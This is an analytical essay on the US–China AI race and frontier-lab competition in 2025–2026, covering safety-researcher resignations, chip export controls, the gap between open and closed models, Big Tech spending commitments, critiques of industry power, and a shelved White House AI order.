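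Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10% but considered current models low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* in Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

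Robinson's complaint deserves extra weight because outsiders rely on the documents he was responsible for. If he distrusted the culture that produced them, readers have reason to be warier of them too. But "broken" could describe a company that hurries because of Google or its investors, or one that is simply badly run. Coxon's warning is also mainly about the danger of the work. Hubinger seems to agree with much of it but has stayed, so the two men may disagree more about what an employee should do than about the danger itself.

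On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The story drew on more than two dozen people "familiar with the internal debates", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026). Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

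Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they are a small fraction of the staff at two companies that employ thousands. Frightened people are more likely to call a reporter, but there is also a bias in the other direction, because employees usually own shares that would lose value if the company stopped. The report is credible because neither company denied its central point.

When a company trains a model that its own staff consider too dangerous to release, and then keeps it in-house, the evidence about racing is mixed. The company has shown restraint towards customers, but it has not slowed its research enough to satisfy its staff. As Anthropic noted in its reply, an unreleased model can still do harm or help to build its successor. If companies keep more of their best systems to themselves, outsiders will learn less from releases about how fast the companies are racing.

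### Whether a careful company should stay in front

In 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". They helped found OpenAI later that year. In 2021, a group of OpenAI employees who thought the company was not careful enough left to start Anthropic. Both companies cited safety as a reason for their founding, and both added to the competition.

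Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming whatever the company does, so it's better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. Such developers, it says, can study the most capable models, set an example that rivals copy, and speak to governments with authority. Anthropic gives much the same reason for not promising to pause alone.

There is decent evidence that AI companies copy their rivals' safety practices. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks within nine months. OpenAI says in footnotes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped inform its criteria for which dangers to track. The companies might not have adopted the same practices if a research institute with no frontier model had suggested them.

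The practices that spread, though, were mostly testing and paperwork, which are fairly easy to adopt. The promise to pause would have been far harder to keep, and Anthropic weakened it before establishing it as a norm. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals suggests that companies also copy each other's exceptions.

An earlier decision by Anthropic is harder to interpret. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that Claude was now less far ahead of what the public already had. Anthropic's supporters can say that holding back only let a rival go first, but Anthropic had also shown that it could do useful safety research on a powerful model without selling it. It could not have paid for many more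 models that way, so anyone who argues that it should stay at the frontier soon has to argue that it needs revenue too.

Some arithmetic shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that without the careful company, whoever builds the first really dangerous system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If the careful company joins, it has a one-in-four chance of being the one that builds it, and its own risk would be only 10%. But an extra competitor makes the others hurry, so their risk rises to 24%. The overall chance of disaster is then

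¼ × 10% + ¾ × 24% = 20.5%

That is slightly worse than if the careful company had stayed out. If the others' risk rose only to 22%, the total risk would be 19% and joining would help. Joining makes no difference when the others' risk is about 23.3%. So even a company that is twice as safe as its rivals does harm if its presence makes them much more reckless, though it does good if its example makes them a little more careful. Nobody has measured either effect, and the company's own judgement of them is suspect because concluding that it does good lets it stay in business.

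Individual employees face a smaller version of the same choice, whether to stay or leave. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The events of September offer some support for both options. Beaumont reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns, which they could not have done had they already resigned. But Siddiqui notes that OpenAI's more cautious mood followed resignations and viral warnings from former researchers. The two kinds of pressure probably depended on each other, because outside warnings make a company more likely to listen to the researchers who remain, and a company with nobody left to raise concerns would have less reason to listen.

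### How far the record settles the cause

In the Google and GPT-4o episodes, the companies hurried reviews around the time of a rival's move, which is good evidence that competition can affect safety work. The episodes don't show how large the effect is, because nobody knows how Google or OpenAI would have behaved without competitors. Grey and Segerie list race dynamics separately from corporate indifference, by which they mean accepting known risks for profit, and an indifferent company might have rushed GPT-4o out even if it had no rivals.

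Companies in the same race also behave differently. Grey and Segerie reproduce the Future of Life Institute's grades from summer 2025 for how well developers were preparing for existential risks. Anthropic got the highest grade, a D, while the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu scored zero. If competition alone decided how careful companies were, the grades should have been closer together, so leadership, law and the beliefs of the staff must matter too. A critic of racing would expect every company to get a low grade, but the grades would also be low if nobody yet knew how to prepare.

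The autumn pauses rule out an unlimited race to the bottom, but there may still be a milder one, in which rivalry makes developers move faster than they otherwise would until an accident frightens them. To test this, researchers would need to compare each company's planned and actual testing times with the dates when it learned of a rival's launch. Companies are unlikely to volunteer this information, but courts sometimes force them to hand over records. Altman's 2015 email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and California's case could make more records public.

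Motive is the hardest thing to establish from the record. Anthropic could have adopted its new policy out of fear of a careless rival or out of a wish to dominate, and observers could tell which only once every close competitor had proved that it was being careful. Anthropic has promised in writing to delay its own models in that case if necessary, but no one has yet been able to test that promise.

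## What governments have said and done about the race

Governments explain their part in the race more openly than companies do, because they have to persuade voters, allies and each other. On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Three days later, in Shanghai, China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a plan for governing AI through the United Nations. The two countries' conduct over computer chips doesn't closely fit the impression these documents give, that the United States wants to dominate and China wants to cooperate.

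### What Washington means by winning

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by describing the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The administration argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. This makes the race more like competition for a market than for an invention, and the administration set no target for AGI or superintelligence. It wanted allies to buy American chips, models and software rather than turn to rivals, and it thought slow adoption by hospitals and other large organisations was holding the country back more than a lack of good models.

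At the front of the plan, Trump says that rivals are racing to exploit AI and that the United States must therefore have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He thus put in writing the desire for dominance that Leo XIV had to infer from the way states behave. But the word may mean less than it seems to, because his administration also uses it in the name of its National Energy Dominance Council.

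Axios (2025) interpreted the plan as permission for industry to move as fast as it liked for the sake of global competition. That is mostly fair. The administration told agencies to repeal rules that hindered AI and to consider a state's AI laws when handing out AI funding. But it admitted that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and it proposed research on controlling AI. It also proposed government tests of whether frontier models could help with weapons or cyberattacks. It justified the research by saying that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, which is a good reason to fund safety work that makes a system more useful but not to take precautions that only slow a system down.

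Vice President Vance had been blunter at an international summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said that he had not come to talk about AI safety and that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He also suspected that big companies ask for safety rules to keep out smaller competitors. He closed by saying that safety still mattered but opportunity had to come first (lmmx, 2025, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*). More than 60 nations then signed a joint statement, but the United States did not, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Vance assumed much the same trade-off between precaution and speed as Armstrong and colleagues, but drew the opposite lesson.

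Trump's remarks shifted during the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

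Trump's condition about China is the most informative of these remarks. He sounds like a player in a stag hunt, willing to accept limits as long as a rival doesn't pull far ahead. But he did not say which guardrails he had in mind or what China would have to do, and within weeks he was opposing strong regulation altogether.

His administration has still restrained companies when officials saw a specific danger. It asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and in 2026 it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, the American Action Forum notes.

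### What Beijing has asked for

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. The council described AI as a new focus of international competition. It wanted China to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth over a trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time).

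China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about using AI. The State Council set a target of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, across science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Xi Jinping had already told the Politburo that April that Chinese AI should be strongly oriented towards applications. He also called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software.

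Li's governance plan favours common standards, a central role for the United Nations and help for poorer countries to build their own AI. Li also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Leo XIV makes a similar complaint, but Li had more to gain from it. China is the main country Washington is trying to exclude from advanced AI, and foreign firms that build on free Chinese models may later pay for Chinese cloud services. Neither Li's plan nor the word "dominance" is therefore strong evidence of a government's intentions.

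### Whether both are racing for the same thing

In August 2025, Eric Schmidt, who had co-written the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, and the technology analyst Selina Xu argued in The New York Times that China cared much less than Silicon Valley about building superhuman AI and much more about using existing AI. Robot installations are the best evidence for this view. According to the International Federation of Robotics, China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of that year's world total and over eight times as many as the United States.

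Other specialists doubt that adoption and the pursuit of AGI are alternatives. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University describe how officials in Wuhan are putting AI into factories, commerce and public administration, and see this as a possible route to AGI because systems that act in the physical world can learn from it. If they are right, some spending that looks like adoption also funds research on more general systems.

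In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, so the phrase doesn't establish whether China's leaders are pursuing AGI. Chinese companies have been more explicit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said its goal is AGI, and Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence. Xi Jinping and Li Qiang have met Liang, but so far they have set national targets for adopting AI, not for building AGI.

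Countries can also compete for power through adoption. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have historically overtaken their rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, and that inventing it first mattered less. On his account, China could ignore superintelligence and still be trying to overtake the United States. But such a race would be far less dangerous than a race to superintelligence, because it takes decades, no country can win it with a single breakthrough, and a factory owner who buys an unreliable robot bears much of the cost.

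I find the evidence for different priorities fairly convincing. My one large reservation is that a country short of chips will concentrate on adoption whether or not it would prefer to build the largest models. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Nobody knows what China would prioritize if it had as much computing power as the United States.

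### Chips and the security dilemma

The imbalance between the United States and China is partly deliberate. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". In October the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, one aim was to "choke off China's access to the future of AI".

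Robert Jervis thought that a security dilemma was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when states could not tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI chips meet the second condition almost perfectly, because the same chips can train a model for a hospital or for a missile unit. American officials who fear the Chinese army therefore have to restrict chips for hospitals too, and Chinese officials cannot tell whether Washington wants to hold back the army or the whole economy.

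China responded as the theory predicts. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. In May 2024 it set up a third state investment fund for semiconductors, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In October 2025 it announced far wider controls on rare earths, then suspended them within weeks under a truce with Washington. American officials could cite each step as proof that depending on China was dangerous.

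### DeepSeek as a second Sputnik

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that could work through hard problems about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had reported training R1's base model on 2,048 Nvidia chips, with the final run costing about $5.6 million. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in one day. Trump called the release a "wake-up call", and the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment".

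Some people in Washington thought DeepSeek's R1 proved that the chip export controls had failed, or had even forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Others wanted tighter controls, as did Dario Amodei, who argued that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly in line with the industry's usual rate of improvement and that China would need millions of chips to keep up.

R1 was poor evidence for either side. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and could sell to China until October 2023. The model therefore shows what a skilled team could do with chips that the first controls allowed, but it is weak evidence about the later controls. The $5.6 million figure also excluded earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of the chips.

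Andreessen's comparison of R1 to Sputnik was apt in a way he may not have intended. Sputnik was a real achievement from which Americans drew a false conclusion about missiles. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind the best closed models when it came out. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think two Chinese models from the summer of 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, deserve the attention more than R1 did.

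### The rule of November 2026

Each version of the controls left gaps, and officials have spent four years closing them. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* reports that exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and that the government had to remind them of this in May 2026. Smuggling is another gap. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

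The largest legal gap in US export controls was that Chinese laboratories, which could not import Nvidia's best chips, could pay to use them in data centres in other countries. The House of Representatives has passed a bill on such remote access more than once, but an earlier version stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Part of the difficulty is legal, because export law was written for goods that cross borders, and a customer who rents computing time does not import any goods.

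On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department got round this by regulating the chips. Under the new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have been nearly three times the threshold. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

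The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to stop companies from using third countries to get around existing restrictions. It also called the products "super intelligence (SI) chips", which was apparently a new name for AI chips, though an official in Beijing might reasonably read more into it.

### Whether controls buy time or speed up the race

The evidence that chips limit Chinese companies is good because it comes largely from the companies themselves. David Feith notes in an analysis published by the Hudson Institute that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all named access to advanced chips as their main constraint. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. The Business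 Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips.

Suppose Moonshot is two months behind the best American model on the day of each release, and falls another day behind every day until the next one. If it releases every six months, its lag grows from two months to eight and averages five. If it releases every twelve months, the lag grows to fourteen and averages eight. If the controls caused that slowdown, they would add about three months to the average lag, even if each release was as impressive as before.

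Three months is enough time for useful safety work, but the administration has not required companies to spend it that way.

The case against export controls is that they strengthen the reasons to race. Chinese leaders see in them evidence that Washington will use any dependence against China, which increases enmity and makes a rival's victory look worse. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a policy of tightening China's access to chips while exporting American technology, and even American security standards, to other countries. Controls also reduce American suppliers' sales. The Asia Society fears they will cripple US makers of chipmaking equipment, and cites New York Fed research that found significant costs to the firms the policy was supposed to protect.

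A shortage of chips may also have made Chinese models harder to control. Krywko points out that by publishing a model's weights, Moonshot lets other organisations run it on their own computers. This is particularly attractive to a company without enough chips. Controls on hardware may therefore have encouraged the release of models that nobody can recall. Chinese developers also had other reasons to publish weights, such as winning users abroad.

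Both cases can be right, because controls can both slow a rival down and make it more determined, though the slowing is better documented. China had set targets for its own chip industry in 2015, well before 2022, so the controls strengthened an existing ambition. There is no direct evidence that they made Chinese laboratories more careless, although in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model a developer with fewer resources can have less to spend on safety.

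Neither the American nor the Chinese government has behaved as if it were in a sprint to superintelligence, since a government that expected chips to decide its survival would be unlikely to sell them to its rival or turn them down. In January 2026, the Trump administration reopened sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip much more powerful than earlier rules allowed. The new rule capped shipments at half the number sold for use in the United States. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that Americans had bought 1.7 million H200s, so China could buy up to 850,000. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators were telling large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, in order to help domestic suppliers.

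Money and industrial policy explain these decisions better than fear or a plan for world domination. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the combination of H200 sales and growing interest in limiting remote access as mixed signals. Mixed signals are a problem in a security dilemma because a rival that cannot tell what a policy is for tends to prepare for the worst. More mixed signals may follow, since in early December Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill.

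### How close the race is

Raschka measures the gap in days. He takes an open-weight model's score on an index of tests and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached that score.

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Date of measurement | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 405B** | United States | Release, July 2024 | 71 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | China | Release, January 2025 | 130 |
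| **Kimi K3** | China | Release, July 2026 | 95 |
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro** | China | Release, 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro** | China | 3 December 2026 | 93 |
| **Amazon Ergo** | United States | Release, 1 December 2026 | 175 |

These figures compare open models with closed ones, but people often treat them as a comparison of China with the United States. That works at present because the best open model is Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But an American open model was 71 days behind in 2024, so the table doesn't prove that China has been steadily catching up. In July 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' view that K3 could narrow the gap within "weeks". Moonshot's next model did narrow it by a month, but the gap widened again by almost as much in the 29 days after the model's release.

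The size of the gap depends as much on the choice of test as on the date. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. That is about twice Raschka's figure, and arguably more relevant to national security. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla estimate that falls in between. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the index Raschka used, but was ahead of it on another index from the same company. Willison recorded that K3.1 Pro was available through Moonshot's own service twelve days before its weights came out, so counting from the earlier date gives 52 days instead of 64.

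Agreeing on a test would not remove all the difficulty of comparing models. Cloutier and colleagues warn that each benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single set of tests cannot compare models fairly over several years. Raschka acknowledges that developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. American companies reportedly have much stronger systems than they sell, so the true gap is probably wider than the public one. Scores also don't reflect how many copies of a model a country can run, and a country that can run seven times as many copies as another is more powerful even if their models are equally good.

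Even so, analysts who put the gap at three to seven months know far more about their rival than the Air Force did during the missile gap scare. Most of the uncertainty about AI is over what companies keep private and what governments intend to do with the technology.

### Military demand

The armed forces want AI regardless of who leads in chatbots. The White House said in the Action Plan that the military must "aggressively adopt" AI to stay pre-eminent, and recommended agreements giving it priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes, and an internal memo of 30 November 2026 sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating.

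Nine days before that memo, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to write the rules, and that governments had not decided whether they would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If both timetables hold, the American command will have been operating for more than a year by the time the draft is due.

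## Who gains from the race and from talk of a race

Private companies pay for most of the AI race, and some have signed contracts that commit them to paying for decades. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports Bloomberg's count of what five American companies had promised to spend as of late October 2026. Alphabet, Google's owner, accounts for more than $1 trillion, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle account for the rest.

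### Three trillion dollars of promises

IT Home, a Chinese technology site, divides Bloomberg's total into $1.3 trillion of lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Some of the leases last 30 years. Meta has promised more than $800 billion, nearly half of it for data-centre leases that have not started. The total includes some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Meta's consumer gadgets and the fees Alphabet and Amazon pay for content, but it excludes existing leases and debt.

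In July, The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* put Alphabet's commitments at about $900 billion and Meta's at about $700 billion, each up roughly $100 billion in three months. Much of this committed spending does not appear on balance sheets. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) compares it to signing a lease on a holiday house for the next five summers, which a bank would not count in the same way as a mortgage.

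The companies have also raised their plans for this year. In February, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $650 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). By October, Fortune was reporting plans of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, for a total of up to $740 billion. The four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Although Alphabet and Meta are among the most profitable companies in the world, both now spend more cash on running and expanding their businesses than they take in.

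OpenAI is a customer in many of these deals. It took in about $13 billion in 2025 and lost about $21 billion, according to TechSpot, and $10.59 billion of its research spending that year went to Microsoft, one of its main investors. Its revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, and $6.7 billion in the second, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026). In the third quarter it reportedly took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web. The Wall Street Journal reported that by the end of November its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year but had barely changed in two months.

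### Why a long lease makes a pause expensive

Suppose a company takes in $12 billion a year from AI services and spends $10 billion of it on computing. If its executives want to slow down and it rents the computers by the month, stopping for a year costs it $2 billion in lost profit. If it has signed a 20-year lease, it still owes the $10 billion, so the same pause costs it $12 billion, six times as much.

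The company can use the leased computers to serve existing models, as OpenAI could during its autumn pauses, so the lease does not oblige it to train a more powerful one. But it does need paying work for the machines, which gives it a reason to build a stronger model if customers would otherwise leave for a rival, or if it has ordered more computers than its present models can keep busy. Alphabet's commitments are nearly eight times what they were a year earlier, so it is evidently counting on much more demand than it has now.

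Other companies depend on the same bet. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that the big cloud companies have yet to fill. The Decoder describes a cycle in which large technology companies invest in AI start-ups, which spend the money on the investors' cloud services, and those sales help to justify more data centres. If OpenAI decided to grow more slowly, its suppliers would have empty buildings to pay for, so they have a strong interest in its rapid growth.

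These contracts help explain why the race is hard to stop, but not why it started. The executives who now face these bills chose to sign the leases, whether they wanted to dominate the market or feared that a competitor would take the computers first.

They may also have signed because customers wanted the product. In October 2025 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company had been short of computing power for many quarters and was not catching up. "Demand is increasing", she said, according to *Big Tech Is Spending More Than Ever on AI* (2025). Some of that demand comes from start-ups spending their investors' money, but OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, which came largely from people and businesses paying for a service, had almost tripled in a year. Users also benefit from OpenAI's losses, because its investors in effect pay part of the cost of every answer.

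Anthropic, Google and several Chinese laboratories offer models comparable to OpenAI's, so OpenAI is not in a position to do what people usually worry about with such losses, which is to sell cheaply until its competitors are gone and then raise its prices. Cloud providers and chipmakers are in a stronger position because they get paid whichever model wins, as long as their customers can afford to pay.

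### The secular critics

Secular critics share Leo XIV's complaint that a few companies hold too much power, and they give more detail about money. The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, published one of the fullest of these critiques, *Artificial Power*, in 2025. *Artificial Power* argues that people should ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. It says companies that already have the computers, data and customers benefit from the belief that bigger models are better. It also says these companies use talk of an arms race with China to win government support and avoid scrutiny.

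The first part of this argument concerns effects and has held up well. OpenAI and Anthropic looked like challengers to the old technology companies but now owe them around a trillion dollars for computing. The part about China is a claim about motive, so it needs evidence of what executives believed when they invoked China, not just evidence that they benefited.

AI Now judged the technology less well. It wrote that no profit-making uses existed "or are even on the horizon", and that AI often does not work. OpenAI still loses money, but it takes in $10 billion a quarter, so it has clearly found uses that people will pay for. The argument about power does not depend on the products being bad, and would arguably be stronger if they were good, because people would find them harder to give up.

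Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered OpenAI since 2019, compares AI companies to colonial empires in *Empire of AI* (2025). She argues that they take other people's writing and art, rely on badly paid workers in poorer countries to clean and label data, and hire so many researchers that few are left to study AI independently. They justify all this, she argues, by presenting themselves as a good empire that has to beat a bad one. OpenAI's history gives her some support, since the rival it had to beat was Google in 2015 and China by 2025.

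But Hao also describes people at OpenAI who sincerely believe they are building AGI, some with hope and some with dread. Her book therefore supports more than one account of why the companies race. Sincere believers might exploit a data worker in Kenya just as a cynic would, so her evidence about what the industry does to others can be right even if nobody in it mainly wants power.

Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* that some criticism strengthens the industry. They call the subjects of this criticism decoys because, while critics argue about them, investors and executives continue to arrange the contracts, data centres and political connections that give them lasting power.

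Vertesi and colleagues describe five decoys: what AI really is, whether it is inevitable, which jobs it will disrupt, how to make it safe, and how to regulate it. In the safety decoy, a critic warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, and companies agree but say they are best placed to prevent it. Investors take this to mean that the product will be extraordinarily powerful, and the public is told that responsible people are working on the danger, but nobody has asked who owns the data centres. Vertesi and colleagues treat the race between countries as part of the inevitability decoy, because it makes one future look unavoidable and leaves open only who will control it.

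At first they are careful about attributing motive. They write that the misdirection may be "intentional or not", and that well-meaning critics created some of the decoys. But they conclude that "the game is rigged", which seems to imply that someone rigged it.

Two problems limit the argument. First, a warning can be both useful to a company and true. If an AI system could escape human control, discussing that danger is not a distraction, even if doing so raises the company's share price. Second, the theory is difficult to test. Vertesi and colleagues interpret opposition to regulation as self-interest, which is often fair, but they also say that companies seek regulation to strengthen their position, citing Altman's 2023 request to Congress for a licensing system. If supporting and opposing a rule both count as evidence of a struggle for power, a company's position on the rule does little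 to test the theory.

### The bargain that Abiri calls the Regulation Sacrifice

Abiri, whose article on deregulation appeared earlier, studies how talk of a race affects law. Regulation Sacrifice is his name for the governing belief that a country should drop or postpone safety rules because speed will do more for its security than the rules would. He argues that this makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow companies enough to matter, and coming first adds more to the country's security than hasty deployment takes away.

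His evidence against a lasting lead is mostly good. In 2024, American companies had far more computing power and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment, against $9.3 billion in China, yet Chinese models closed most of the gap in tests. On one general-knowledge test, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. That figure somewhat exaggerates the change, because the gap between the best models has to shrink as they approach full marks. Raschka's estimate of a lead of about three months in December 2026 is a better guide. By that estimate, leads are short but still exist.

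Abiri is less convincing on whether rules slow companies down. He points out that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. Some rules probably do work like that, but OpenAI said its safeguards this summer caused great cost and delays, so at least some precautions slow companies down.

He then argues that deregulation makes countries less safe over three periods:

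| | The danger | What deregulation removes |
|---|---|---|
| **Near term** | Cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation | Disclosure rules, checks on where content came from, and liability |
| **Medium term** | Help with making biological weapons | Screening of DNA orders, tests of dangerous models, and liability |
| **Long term** | AGI that people cannot control | The means of keeping it under human control |

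The case about biological weapons is the easiest to accept. A company that sells synthetic DNA can check its orders without delaying any AI developer, so a country that drops the check becomes less safe without speeding up AI development. The near-term case is weaker because foreign attackers can use foreign open-weight models, which American rules do not cover. The long-term case is the hardest to accept because precautions against losing control of AGI could delay a developer considerably, and a short lead might matter more if AI begins to improve itself. Abiri answers that racing means being first to press "a button we cannot un-push". That is persuasive if the chance of disaster is high, but someone who thinks it is low will still want to know what happens if a rival presses the button instead.

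Abiri believes that the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it suits powerful interests. His best evidence is that OpenAI and Google cited competition with China to argue against a patchwork of state laws when the government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. He also quotes Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Zuckerberg had an obvious interest in Congress believing this, but it may also have been true. Chinese models and chips show that China is a serious competitor.

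The same race can also support more oversight. Anthropic and OpenAI both told the government that it should be able to assess powerful models quickly. According to MRC Free Speech America, Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that Chinese AI would match Anthropic's Mythos model within six months to a year. Mythos is exceptionally good at finding security flaws, so his forecast is a reason to fix them quickly. The White House drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity in this setting.

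### The order that Trump did not sign

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May 2026. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the leaked draft as about as mild as such an order could be. The draft directed agencies to strengthen their own computer systems and invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before wider release. Participation was voluntary, and the draft explicitly ruled out a licensing system.

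The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already on their way. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead" (Associated Press, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026). This resembles Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 warning that talk of a race could discourage precautions.

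Several accounts say that David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, changed his mind. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks had attended briefings that week and reportedly said he would not oppose the plan. He then called Trump on the morning of the signing. He reportedly argued that voluntary checks would become licensing in practice and slow down releases, and that a later administration could make them compulsory.

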